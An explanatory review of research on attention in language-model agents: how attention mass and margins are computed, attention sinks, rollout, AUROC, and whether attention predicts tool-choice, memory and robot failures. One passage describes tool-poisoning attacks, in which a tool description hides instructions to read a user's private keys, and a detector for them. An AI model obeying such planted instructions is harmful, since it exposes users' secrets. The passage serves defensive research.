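# Attention allocation as a predictor of success or failure in language-model agents, and what reweighting attention shows about causes

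## Attention in a language-model agent and how it is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or editing a file, and receives the results as text. The model itself only reads and writes text, and the surrounding software turns part of its output into actions. All the information the model has about its task (its instructions, the tools it may call, notes from earlier tasks, the steps taken so far) is therefore in one long prompt. Attention is the mechanism inside the model that carries information from one place in this prompt to another, using numerical weights. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record these weights, and researchers have used them to study why agents fail. One possible explanation is that the model gave too little weight to the right tool, instruction or memory. Testing this requires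 a definition of "too little weight", and the same run can meet one definition in use but not another.

### What the prompt contains

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent session as alternating between user requests and stretches of execution, in which the model writes messages and tool calls and the software returns the tools' results. All of this is added to the history, which the model processes along with the rest of its input at the next call. Histories grow quickly, and in one coding session that Yang and colleagues measured, the history had reached 28,309 tokens (the words or pieces of words that these models process) by the last checkpoint.

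A fixed system prompt comes before the history and lists the available tools, each with a name, its parameters and a description in ordinary language. Chen (2026) calls this fixed part the harness in *Looking Is Not Picking*. Some agents also have a memory of earlier tasks. In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which each memory is the record of a past run, and each step in the record contains an observation, reasoning and an action.

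A segment is any labelled part of the prompt, such as one tool definition, the system prompt, or one remembered step. The software that assembles the prompt can record where each segment begins and ends, so it is easy to match tokens to segments.

### From queries and keys to the next token

The model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. The other main part, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately.

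Each layer contains many attention heads working side by side. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position t stands for what the head is matching against, the key at an earlier position j for what that position offers as a match, and the value for what the head will copy if the match is good. The head compares query and key by a dot product, scaled by the square root of their length d. The result is the attention logit:

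s(t, j) = q(t) · k(j) / √d

A function named softmax then turns the logits into shares. It takes the exponential of each and divides by the total:

a(t, j) = exp s(t, j) / [exp s(t, 1) + exp s(t, 2) + … + exp s(t, t)]

The attention weight a(t, j) is the resulting share, between 0 and 1, that this head at position t gives to the token at position j. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sum stops at t because these models cannot use later tokens. For each head and current token, the weights sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it.

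The head's output is the average of the earlier values under these weights:

o(t) = a(t, 1) v(1) + a(t, 2) v(2) + … + a(t, t) v(t)

Another learned matrix maps this output back to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the contributions of all its heads. After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary, and a second softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same equations but omits the feed-forward networks and normalisation steps.

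No single number measures how much attention a model gives a tool. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, has 126 layers of 128 heads, so every pair of tokens has 16,128 attention weights. The fast software that normally runs these models computes attention without storing the weights, so Chen had to use a slower mode that stores them. Outsiders cannot access the attention weights of closed commercial models.

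### Attention mass and attention margin

Some way of adding up is needed. Chen's is the simplest. Choose a set Q of query tokens, the positions whose attention is of interest. For a segment S and a layer with H heads, the attention mass is

m(S) = 1 / (H × |Q|) × the sum of a(q, k) over all heads, all q in Q and all k in S

where |Q| is the number of query tokens. The weights are summed over the tokens of the segment and averaged over heads and query positions, and Chen then averages over layers. The attention margin compares the correct tool with its competitors:

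margin = mass of the correct segment − average mass of the competing segments

Suppose a user asks an agent to call off a meeting. The prompt has 500 tokens and defines three tools, of which `cancel_event` is the right one. Someone has written a very long description for `search_calendar`. Two heads, with invented weights at a single query token, might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Head A | Head B | Head A, per token |
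|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.7000 |
| `cancel_event` (correct) | 20 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.0030 |
| `delete_reminder` | 20 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.0015 |
| `search_calendar` | 200 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Everything else | 259 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |

In head A the margin is 0.06 − (0.03 + 0.10)/2 = −0.005, so by this measure the correct tool, `cancel_event`, receives slightly less attention than the average of the other two. But `search_calendar` has the largest total only because its description is long. Per token, `cancel_event` receives twice the weight of `delete_reminder` and six times that of `search_calendar`, and the margin computed per token is positive (0.003 − 0.001 = 0.002).

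Head B has a margin of 0.40. If a layer has 31 heads like A and one like B, the averaged margin is about 0.008, barely above zero, even though one head clearly singles out the correct tool. In that average, `search_calendar` still has the largest mass of the three, 0.10 against 0.074 for the correct tool. A positive margin does not mean that the correct segment ranks first, because the margin compares it with the average competitor. Papers that report margins are therefore using a different measure from those that report rankings.

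### Attention sinks

The 0.70 on the first token in head A is fairly typical. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B falls on the first token, which is usually a marker for the beginning of the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "attention sinks" for such tokens. To save memory, the researchers discarded all but the most recent tokens, and found that the models broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out.

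Their test with Llama-2-13B shows that the content of these tokens matters little. They measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60. Their explanation is that the softmax makes the weights sum to one, so a head that finds no good match still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first tokens are available to every later position.

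Later work mostly supports this picture. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives very high attention but carries very little information. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector is also unusually short, so a head that puts its weight there adds little to the residual stream. Sinks may still have a useful effect, however. *Contribution Weights* (2026) describes an experiment that set the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and concludes that sinks suppress noise from weakly relevant tokens. Sinks have also been hard to design away. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports adding a learnable slot to absorb the surplus attention, but the first token remained a sink in several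 heads.

The subtraction only partly removes the sink's effect on the margin, although Chen argues that it cancels the sink. Chen also logs the sink's own mass separately as a check. The first token lies outside every tool segment, so it adds nothing to either side of the subtraction, but the weight it takes scales down every tool's mass and therefore the margin. If the first token took 0.40 instead of 0.70 in another prompt, and all the other parts kept their proportions, every tool's mass would double. The margin would double too, although the model would be dividing the rest of its attention exactly as before. Comparing margins across prompts, or across models with stronger and weaker sinks, therefore needs some care. Dividing each mass by the total outside the sink would remove the problem.

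It would not help with sinks inside the segments. Su and colleagues list delimiters and words of little meaning among the tokens that become sinks, and tool definitions tend to be full of brackets, quotation marks and line breaks. Sink attention cancels in the margin if every segment receives the same amount, but a long, heavily punctuated definition may receive more.

### Which token supplies the query, and when

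The choice of the set Q, left open so far, matters more than any other choice for what a measurement can prove. Hong and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its answer, so they measure attention before the agent has written anything. Chen's main measure uses the generated tokens. After the model has written its whole answer, Chen runs the model once more over the prompt and answer together and records the attention weights at the answer's positions.

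Measurements of this second kind are taken after the agent has chosen a tool. Suppose it wrongly writes `delete_reminder`. As it writes the later parts of the name, some heads will attend to where that name already appears in the prompt, since heads commonly copy from earlier text. The agent then needs the tool's parameter list to fill in the arguments. The wrong choice therefore raises attention to `delete_reminder` and lowers the margin of `cancel_event`, so a low margin would be a consequence of the failure rather than an advance predictor of it. Chen acknowledges this and calls the measure post-hoc attribution.

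Measuring attention at the last prompt token avoids the problem, but the measurement is noisier because it comes from a single position. It can also come too early. If the model writes out some reasoning before it names a tool, the choice may form during that reasoning, based on attention weights that were not recorded. In a long run, the measurement also comes before only the current choice, not the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues measure attention at every step and arrange the results in a table, with memory segments as rows and steps as columns. By step seven, the prompt already contains the agent's own output from steps one to six, so weak attention at step seven might result from a mistake at step five.

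A third option is to average attention over the tokens of the user's question. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) do this to rank documents by relevance in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*. They put the question at the end of the prompt, so its tokens come after the documents and before any answer.

### Which heads and which layers

Chen averages over all heads, including inactive ones. The worked example shows this drawback, which gets worse in larger models. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. These made up 46% of all heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. An average over all heads in the largest model is therefore mostly an average over heads that do very little on the prompt in question. Some heads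 of this kind do a great deal on other prompts. Barbero and colleagues examined one head in Gemma 7B that gives its weight to the first token by default but switches sharply to the preceding token when that token is an apostrophe.

The alternative is to pick heads in advance. Hong and colleagues collected decision points where they knew which piece of memory the agent should use. They scored each head by the attention weight it gave that piece from the last prompt token, and kept the top five. To check this choice, they switched off high-scoring heads, ten in a Qwen model and five in a Llama model, in two simulated environments where agents do household tasks and science experiments. Most of the benefit of having a memory disappeared, while switching off randomly chosen heads had only a minor effect. This is decent evidence that the chosen heads matter for using memory. However, the selection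 needs labelled examples, and it favours heads that find the right segment when things go well, so measuring only these heads could miss what other heads do when things go wrong.

Averaging over all layers raises the same issue, because it will dilute a signal found in the deeper ones. In Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues found that the bottom two layers mostly attend to nearby tokens, while the layers above put most of their weight on the first token. In Chen's data, attention to the correct tool rises with depth. Yang and colleagues used four of 48 layers (16, 24, 32 and 40) for one analysis.

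Some newer designs have fewer layers with attention weights to average. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an architecture in which only one layer in four uses ordinary attention over the whole prompt. The other three pass along a fixed-size summary, so they have no softmax weights on earlier tokens to record. The paper also describes gates that can reduce a head's output to zero whatever its attention weights are, so a large attention mass in a gated model may belong to a head that contributes almost nothing.

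### Correcting for length and for habit

Yang and colleagues deal with long segments by averaging the weight over a segment's tokens, as in the last column of the table. In the coding session mentioned above, the blocks with the highest attention per token made up a tenth of the history and held 65% of the attention, so the differences are large. Averaging has its own bias, since a long segment with one crucial sentence will score low. In one of their test sessions a selector working from attention scores alone kept a 215-character remark by the agent and dropped the 9,116-character block that stated the task. The agent then invented a different problem and set about solving it. (The limited space may have counted against the long block as well.)

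Hong and colleagues instead leave the observations, which can be extremely long, out of each memory segment. They also correct for the length of the prompt. If attention were spread evenly over n tokens, each would receive 1/n, so weights shrink as the run goes on even when nothing else changes. Multiplying each weight by n makes weights comparable across prompt lengths. In the 500-token example, a token of `cancel_event` scores 500 × 0.003 = 1.5, or one and a half times an even share. The correction assumes that attention to each token falls as 1/n. In the one head that Li and colleagues tracked in LLaMA2-7B, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant during each reply and dropped between turns. Multiplying by n there would show attention to the system prompt rising during each reply, even though it barely changed.

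A segment gets some attention whatever the user asks. Yang and colleagues held 32 histories fixed and changed only the request. Rewording it moved 5.3% of the attention between blocks on average, and asking about a different file moved 10.1%, so around nine tenths of the attention stayed where it was. To remove this background, the re-ranking study by Chen and colleagues measures each document's attention with the real question and subtracts its attention with the meaningless question "N/A". The background includes a good deal of attention to punctuation, so the subtraction also helps with sinks inside segments. If the method avoids length bias, the subtraction is a more likely reason than the one Chen and colleagues suggest, which is that each token's weights sum to one. The weights in head A also sum to one, and the longest definition still scored highest.

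### Attention rollout

All these measures take the weights of each layer at face value. From the second layer on, however, the vector at a position already contains material from other positions, so a weight on the token "cancel" is really a weight on a mixture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the original tokens. For each layer, average the attention matrix A over heads and combine it in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual stream carrying each position forward unchanged:

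Â = ½ A + ½ I

Rollout then multiplies the matrices Â of all the layers together. This is equivalent to multiplying the weights along each path from an input token to the final position and adding up the results, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows for a small case. For example, with two tokens and two layers, the second token might give the first a weight of 0.6 in layer one and 0.2 in layer two. Halving these weights gives 0.3 and 0.1. One path crosses to the second token in layer one and stays there in layer two (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27). The other stays at the first token in layer one and crosses in layer two (1 × 0.1 = 0.1). The first token's rollout score is the sum, 0.37.

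Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention weights. But every token in that model could attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour the start of the text in models whose tokens can attend only to earlier ones, which include the models behind today's agents.

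Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, confirmed this by replacing words in prompts for four such models and recording how much the answer changed. The problem arises because the number of paths grows rapidly with distance. In a model with 28 layers, 28 paths lead to the final position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token a hundred places back. Rollout therefore tended to give higher scores to tokens farther from the answer (rank correlations with closeness to the answer were between −0.91 and −0.54). A score based on only the strongest path predicted the effects of replacement much better. Their prompts had at most 307 tokens, far fewer than an agent's.

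Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the normalisation, and it fixes the residual stream's share at one half without a strong reason. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) reports that the image model DINOv2-L performs well on tasks that need detail at each pixel, even though rollout implies that all positions end up nearly identical, which would make the model useless for those tasks.

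### AUROC, or how well a score separates successes from failures

Studies usually compare such measures by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

Suppose an agent succeeds on three tasks, with margins of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.02, and fails on two, with margins of 0.04 and 0.01. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher margin in all but one (0.02 against 0.04), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the margins, so doubling them all would not change it. It can also be used to compare any other two groups. Jin and colleagues used it to measure how well different scores separate the words that carry an answer from the other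 words in their synthetic prompts. Their strongest-path score had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, and rollout had 0.58 to 0.73.

AUROC can mislead in two ways. First, it is unreliable when there are very few successes or failures. In Chen's first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 2 of 900 trials and had an AUROC of 0.974, but each failure determines half of that figure, and Chen rightly declines to interpret it. Second, pooling results from different models can distort it. If one model's success and failure score 0.30 and 0.20, and another's score 0.10 and 0.05, each model has a perfect AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the first model's failure scores higher than the second model's success. Something like this probably explains why the pooled AUROC in Chen's rollout results is 0.446, below chance, even though the four models individually have AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.66.

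AUROC can also help estimate how much a measurement on generated tokens depends on copying. On real tool-calling tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, Chen's margin had a pooled AUROC of 0.893. When Chen excluded the tokens of the just-written tool name from Q and the tool names from the definitions, the AUROC fell only to 0.877. That drop is about 4% of the original margin above chance, so literal copying of names explains little of the result. The measurement is still not a forecast, because the tokens left in Q are largely the arguments, which the agent writes to suit the tool it has already picked. At the last prompt token, before the agent had generated anything, the AUROC was 0.787.

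### Three questions about attention and failure

Suppose the attention weights have been measured well and the calendar agent has called `delete_reminder`. Getting from the weights to an explanation of that call involves three separate questions.

Attention predicts the outcome if, across many runs, low margins go with failures more often than high margins do. AUROC measures this. Attention can predict the outcome even if it has no influence on it, for instance because confusing requests both spread the attention and lead to errors. Li and colleagues saw a chatbot's attention to its system prompt fall over the same kind of long conversation in which chatbots stopped following their instructions, and described this as "merely the co-occurrence" of the two.

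Testing whether changing attention changes the outcome requires an intervention, such as adding a constant to the attention logits of the `cancel_event` segment and running the same request again. If the agent now calls the right tool, changing attention to that segment can change the agent's choice.

Even if reweighting attention can change an agent's outcome, that does not establish that attention caused the original failure. Hong and colleagues describe a household agent that should have heated a mug in a microwave but opened the microwave instead. The agent had given plenty of attention to the remembered step with the heating action, but apparently went wrong because that step also contained misleading words about opening the microwave. They call this pattern "attended but wrong" and distinguish it from "missed relevant memory", where the useful step gets little weight at the critical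 moment. Putting more weight on the right segment might rescue either kind of run, but a lack of attention is a possible cause only of the second kind of failure.

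## Whether attention predicts success or failure

Reported AUROCs for attention range from chance to almost 1. Much of this spread comes from whether the researchers measured attention before or after the agent made its choice, and whether success depended mainly on finding the right part of the prompt.

### Choosing a tool

In Chen's simple synthetic tasks, each prompt defines six tools and makes a request that only one of them fits. Chen varied the position of the correct tool and the length of the descriptions, and ran 900 trials on each of four models. The attention margin over the generated tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.751, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.686 to 0.817. At the last prompt token, before the model had chosen, the AUROC was 0.603.

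These figures rest on very few failures. The models chose correctly in 97.7% of the trials, which leaves about 83 failures. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B together had only five of these, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's AUROC of 1.000 is based on three. The other two models had about 40 failures each. Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.799 for attention after the choice and 0.718 for attention before it. Qwen2.5-7B had 0.679 and 0.530, so its attention before the choice was almost useless as a predictor.

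The margin can also vary a lot while the outcome stays the same. It averaged 0.045 when the correct tool was first in the list, 0.027 when it was in the middle and 0.041 when it was last, but the models almost always succeeded in all three cases.

To produce more failures, Chen built a harder version in which the wrong tools are near-synonyms of the correct one, such as `get_weather_forecast` beside `get_current_weather`. AUROCs on this version ranged from 0.553 to 0.926 across seven models, so one model's AUROC is a poor predictor of another's. Model size does not explain the differences. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.922, 0.553, 0.793, 0.628 and 0.926.

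Attention predicted errors better on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The pooled AUROCs given earlier, 0.893 after the choice and 0.787 before it, come from 300 tasks with real tool definitions on each of three models. The confidence interval for the pre-choice AUROC is 0.731 to 0.840, well above chance, so attention predicts some errors before the model makes them. One possible reason for the improvement is that BFCL requests vary much more in difficulty, which can link low margins to failures even if attention has no effect on the choice.

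Chen tested for copying of the tool's name by leaving the just-written name out of the query tokens. This lowered the pooled AUROC only slightly, but individual models changed more. The AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 0.824 to 0.905. The small pooled change is therefore weak evidence that copying hardly matters in any given model.

The gap between attention measurements taken before and after a tool choice is widest in a test with several steps. Chen used the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers with the help of 14 tools, and supplied the correct history before every step. Two small Qwen models picked the wrong tool about half the time. Attention measured after the choice separated right choices from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.985 and 0.998, while attention measured before it had AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.73. Chen calls the high figures "structurally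 trivial", since these tasks have only seven different correct tools. The low figures matter in practice for methods that use attention to correct a choice before the model makes it. Chen had improved tool selection on BFCL by letting attention at the last prompt token override the model's uncertain choices, but the same method lowered accuracy by 27 points on τ-bench.

### Other signals, and monitoring without an answer key

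Chen also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether the call will fail. Its input was the residual stream after the final layer, just before the model chose. On the near-synonym tasks, the probe had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98 for the two models with enough failures to interpret, compared with 0.922 and 0.573 for the attention margin. When trained on shuffled labels, the probe performed at chance, so the result is not simple overfitting.

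On BFCL, the margin did better than the probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.898 against 0.736) and slightly worse for Qwen2.5-7B (0.824 against 0.857). Chen concludes that the better predictor depends on the benchmark. However, the comparison favours the margin, because Chen measured it after the choice, while the probe used only information available before the choice. The margin measured before the choice had a pooled AUROC of 0.787 on BFCL, about midway between the probe's two results.

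The margin also can't be used to catch errors in a running agent, because computing it requires knowing which tool is correct, whereas the probe needs correct answers only during training. The probability that the model gives to the correct tool has the same limitation as the margin, and it did nearly as well on the near-synonym tasks, with an AUROC of 0.656 against 0.691 for the margin. The margin was ahead on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and slightly behind on the 1.5-billion one. The probability of the most likely first token can be computed without knowing the correct tool, and had an AUROC of 0.619.

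Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, avoids the problem by measuring the structure of the whole attention pattern. The method treats tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the strength of the links between them. One measure from graph theory describes how well connected the network is. Three others combine the network with the model's hidden states, for example by checking whether strongly linked tokens have similar vectors. Noël tested three small models on 1,000 tool calls each, of which 20% to 22% contained errors such as invented function names or wrong parameters. The best combinations of features had AUROCs of 0.845 to 0.900.

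These are good results for a method that works without the right answer. But four measures in each of 32 layers give 128 features and about 265 million possible sets of five, so the best set will look better than it is unless Noël chose it on separate data. It is also hard to tell how much of the success is due to attention. On financial tool calls, the best single feature for Llama-3.1-8B was the only measure that uses attention alone, and its AUROC was 0.696.

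The single feature that Noël describes as giving near-perfect detection of Llama's errors did little better than flagging every call. It caught 213 of the 217 errors (98.2%), but its precision was 23.6%, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging all 1,000 would have caught every error with a precision of 21.7%. The feature's AUROC was 0.541.

One type of failure does leave a clear trace in attention. In a tool-poisoning attack, someone offers the agent a tool whose description contains hidden instructions, such as to read the user's private keys before creating a directory. The agent then misuses a legitimate tool and never calls the poisoned one, so a record of its calls does not reveal the source of the problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, built a detector that computes a ratio for every tool that the agent did not call:

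ratio = E(uncalled tool) / [E(user's request) + E(called tool)]

E is the sum of the squared attention weights from the generated call to that segment, after a filter removes attention sinks. Squaring keeps many tiny weights from adding up to a large total. If the ratio is above a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and identifies the uncalled tool as the cause.

Wang and colleagues tested seven set-ups with models from four families. In the harder version of the test, every prompt contained poisoned text, and the detector had to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. AUROCs ranged from 0.908 to 0.991. When the detector caught an attack, it identified the right tool at least 95% of the time.

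A hijacked call takes its purpose, and often its arguments, from the poisoned description, and the model must attend to text to copy it. Strong attention to a tool the agent did not call is therefore close to being part of the failure itself. Wang and colleagues use attention only as a practical signal and do not claim that it explains the model's decisions. They measure it after the agent has written the call, which is still early enough to block the call.

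### Using memories of earlier tasks

Hong and colleagues give the most detailed account of an agent's attention when it fails. They measure attention in the five heads described earlier, which they call "retrieval heads". They chose these heads using labelled examples from tasks that an agent failed without a memory and solved with one. For each task, another language model identified the decisive step and the piece of memory that led to it. The chosen heads are in the middle layers of both agents (layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B, 13 and 14 in Llama-3.1-8B).

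Their table of memory segments and steps has one entry for each segment i and step t:

C(i, t) = (n / 5) × the sum of a(q, k) over the five heads and the reasoning and action tokens k in segment i

where q is the last prompt token before step t, and n is the length of the prompt at that point. To check that high scores are meaningful, they removed a fifth of the segments from each memory. Removing the highest-scoring fifth clearly hurt performance, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth hardly mattered. Together with the head-masking test described earlier, this is good evidence that the agent uses the segments it attends to. One weakness is that the scores are sums over tokens, so segments with longer reasoning tend to score higher. Removing them may also have taken away more text.

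When a run fails, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) looks for the first wrong step and the memory segment that should have guided it. The same model then receives the attention scores for that step and sorts the failure into one of three patterns. The first two, "attended but wrong" and "missed relevant memory", are described above. In the third, "distracted by irrelevant memory", a different segment receives a lot of attention. For example, one household agent should have taken a bar of soap from a countertop but walked to a sink instead. The remembered step about the soap received attention, but the next remembered step received more, and it contained the action the agent wrongly took.

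A small difference in score can change which of these patterns a failure fits. A segment has high attention if it scores more than 1.5 times the average for that step and more than half of the highest score anywhere in the table. In an example that Hong and colleagues print with their instructions to Gemini, these thresholds were 95 and 204. The useful segment scored 242 and another scored 208, so the failure was classed as distraction. If the second score had been five points lower, the failure would have been classed as "attended but wrong".

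The patterns also describe failures but do not show how well attention predicts them. An agent might also overlook a useful segment at some step of a successful run, then recover or not need it. Estimating how much a dip in attention raises the chance of failure requires knowing how often this happens.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the diagnoses help to fix the memories. Depending on the pattern, Gemini corrects the misleading segment, makes the overlooked one more prominent, or rewrites both the useful segment and the distracting one. It keeps a change to the memory of a failed run only if the agent then does better on the same task. The researchers made these changes on training tasks and tested the resulting memories on new ones. They also tested a version without the second stage, so that Gemini edits the memory from the text alone.

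| Agent and environment | Original memory | Edited from text alone | Edited with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld (household tasks) | 70.9 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld (experiments) | 67.7 | 68.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen, WebShop (online shopping) | 51.0 | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama, ALFWorld | 26.1 | 37.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama, ScienceWorld | 76.2 | 80.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama, WebShop | 41.5 | 54.9 | 63.3 |

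On average, the full method raised the score by 14.0 points. Editing from text alone raised it by 7.1 points, and the attention-guided stage added the other 6.9.

Even this probably overstates the contribution of attention. Removing the second stage removes both the attention scores and an extra round of analysis by a strong model. In the ScienceWorld version, the second stage must also add a note to the memory that begins "IMPORTANT NOTE" and states the correct action, which could help regardless of the attention scores. A fairer control would keep the second stage but shuffle the scores. Some of the differences are also small. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test set of 134 tasks, so the gap between 77.6% and 81.3% would be only five tasks. The ScienceWorld results exclude the longest types of task because storing their attention weights took too much memory.

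One result is some evidence that attention scores supply information that the text does not contain. Hong and colleagues compared their method with one that summarises past runs into reusable workflows. With Qwen on ALFWorld, most of their method's advantage came from memories with the "missed" and "distracted" patterns. The workflow method did better on "attended but wrong" memories, where the problem is visible in the text.

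Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) had mixed results with a related idea in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. They tried to locate the decisive error in failed runs, which is difficult because the steps after a mistake, with their error messages and repeated attempts, often look worse than the mistake itself. Their method gives each step an error score based on hidden states, then credits part of the later steps' scores to the earlier steps they attend to.

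On one benchmark, using attention weights increased the share of errors located correctly from 39.2% to 47.6%. A rule favouring earlier steps reached only 40.7%, so the weights did more than favour earlier steps. On a much larger benchmark, however, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 61.8%. The weights came from a separate model that processed the finished transcripts. They show which steps build on which, and could be useful for that even if the failing agent's own attention was quite different.

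### Picking up the right object

The strongest result for attention early in a task comes from robotics. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They recorded one attention head in 80 simulated episodes, of which 44 succeeded and 36 failed. In this study, a segment is the part of the image that an object covers.

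Attention mass on the object the robot had to pick up predicted success with an AUROC of 0.93 early in the episode and 0.78 over the whole episode. Early attention per unit of image area had an AUROC of 0.89 for the same object but only 0.55 for the place where the robot would later have to put it. So successful episodes are not simply ones in which the attention head is more focused in general.

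Park and colleagues chose this head using four episodes from a different group of tasks. They looked for attention to the relevant object, not for a link with success, so they did not pick the head for how well it separated these 80 episodes. The sample is small, but a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the 0.93 at roughly 0.87 to 0.99.

The definition of "early" is more of a problem. The early window ends when the robot first picks something up or after a third of the episode, whichever comes first. A robot that quickly grasps the object therefore has a short window, while one that never grasps anything has a long window that includes time spent stuck or reaching for the wrong thing. Because the measurement depends partly on how the episode is going, a window of fixed length would be a cleaner test. The 0.93 is also the best of five statistics. If the 80 episodes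 come from several tasks, some of it may reflect differences between tasks, since a small or partly hidden object could both attract less attention and be harder to grasp.

### A message about a broken tool

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, provide the clearest case in which more attention did not come with a larger effect. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 tasks that required a command-line tool, and broke the tool so that every command returned an error. Each task ran in six conditions. In five of them, the model received a different message once it had made at least five attempts and its output had become more uncertain. In the control condition, it received no message. The main outcomes were how long the model kept trying and whether it gave up, which is a sensible response to a tool that cannot work.

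Two of the five messages were technical and suggested a permissions problem. Two reassured the model that it was not to blame and could stop. Each kind came in an impersonal version ("System notice") and a first-person version ("I can see"). The fifth message contained the words of the first-person reassuring message in random order. The word counts in this table come from the printed messages.

| Message | Words | Attention to message | Runs in which the model gave up |
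|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, scrambled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

The scrambled message drew the most attention and had no effect on giving up. The most effective message drew less attention than two of the others. (It may have worked simply because "You can stop if you want" is a more direct form of permission than "The option to stop is available", as Santana and Vico acknowledge.)

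They conclude that attention follows surprising wording. That is plausible for the scrambled message, but length is a simpler explanation for the four coherent ones. They describe their measure as a mean weight, but values this large have to be totals over all the tokens of a message, because the weights over the entire prompt add up to one. The coherent messages rank in the same order by length as by attention, and each receives between 0.010 and 0.012 per word, compared with 0.015 for the scrambled message. The most informative comparison in the study is between the scrambled message and its unscrambled version, because the two contain exactly the same words.

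The attention data come from only one layer, averaged over all its heads, and cover only the 36 tasks in which all five messages were delivered. A few heads elsewhere in the model might have attended strongly to the effective message. The comparison is also between messages, so it doesn't show whether the model was more likely to give up when it attended more to a given message. Attention to the effective message varied very little across tasks (a standard deviation of 0.014), even though the model gave up on some and kept trying on others.

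Hidden states did not reliably predict the outcome either. Santana and Vico trained probes for eight emotions on short stories and applied them to the model's hidden states after each message. The probes gave similar readings for the two reassuring messages on seven of the eight emotions, but the model gave up more than twice as often after the first-person message.

### When attention is informative

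Attention predicts outcomes best when success depends on which part of the prompt the agent uses. Examples include an agent picking one of several tools, a robot reaching for one of several objects, and a poisoned description competing with the user's request. Attention didn't predict the outcome in the broken-tool study because the model had just received a single message, and success depended on what that message meant. Attention weights show how much each token contributes to a head's output, but the meaning is in the vectors that the heads copy and in what later layers do with them.

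The same limit applies even in tasks that involve finding something. In an "attended but wrong" failure, the search succeeds but the next stage goes wrong. On BFCL, the correct tool usually receives the most attention even when the model picks another one. AUROC can still be high, because the correct tool's margin can be smaller in failures than in successes while remaining positive in both.

It also matters whether the texts being compared are similar. Chen's prompts share a format, and every object in the robot study is a patch of the same kind of image. Santana and Vico compared messages that differed in length and wording, both of which affect attention for reasons that have little to do with influence. The same problem arises when someone rewrites a prompt to attract more attention, since scrambling the words would also attract more attention.

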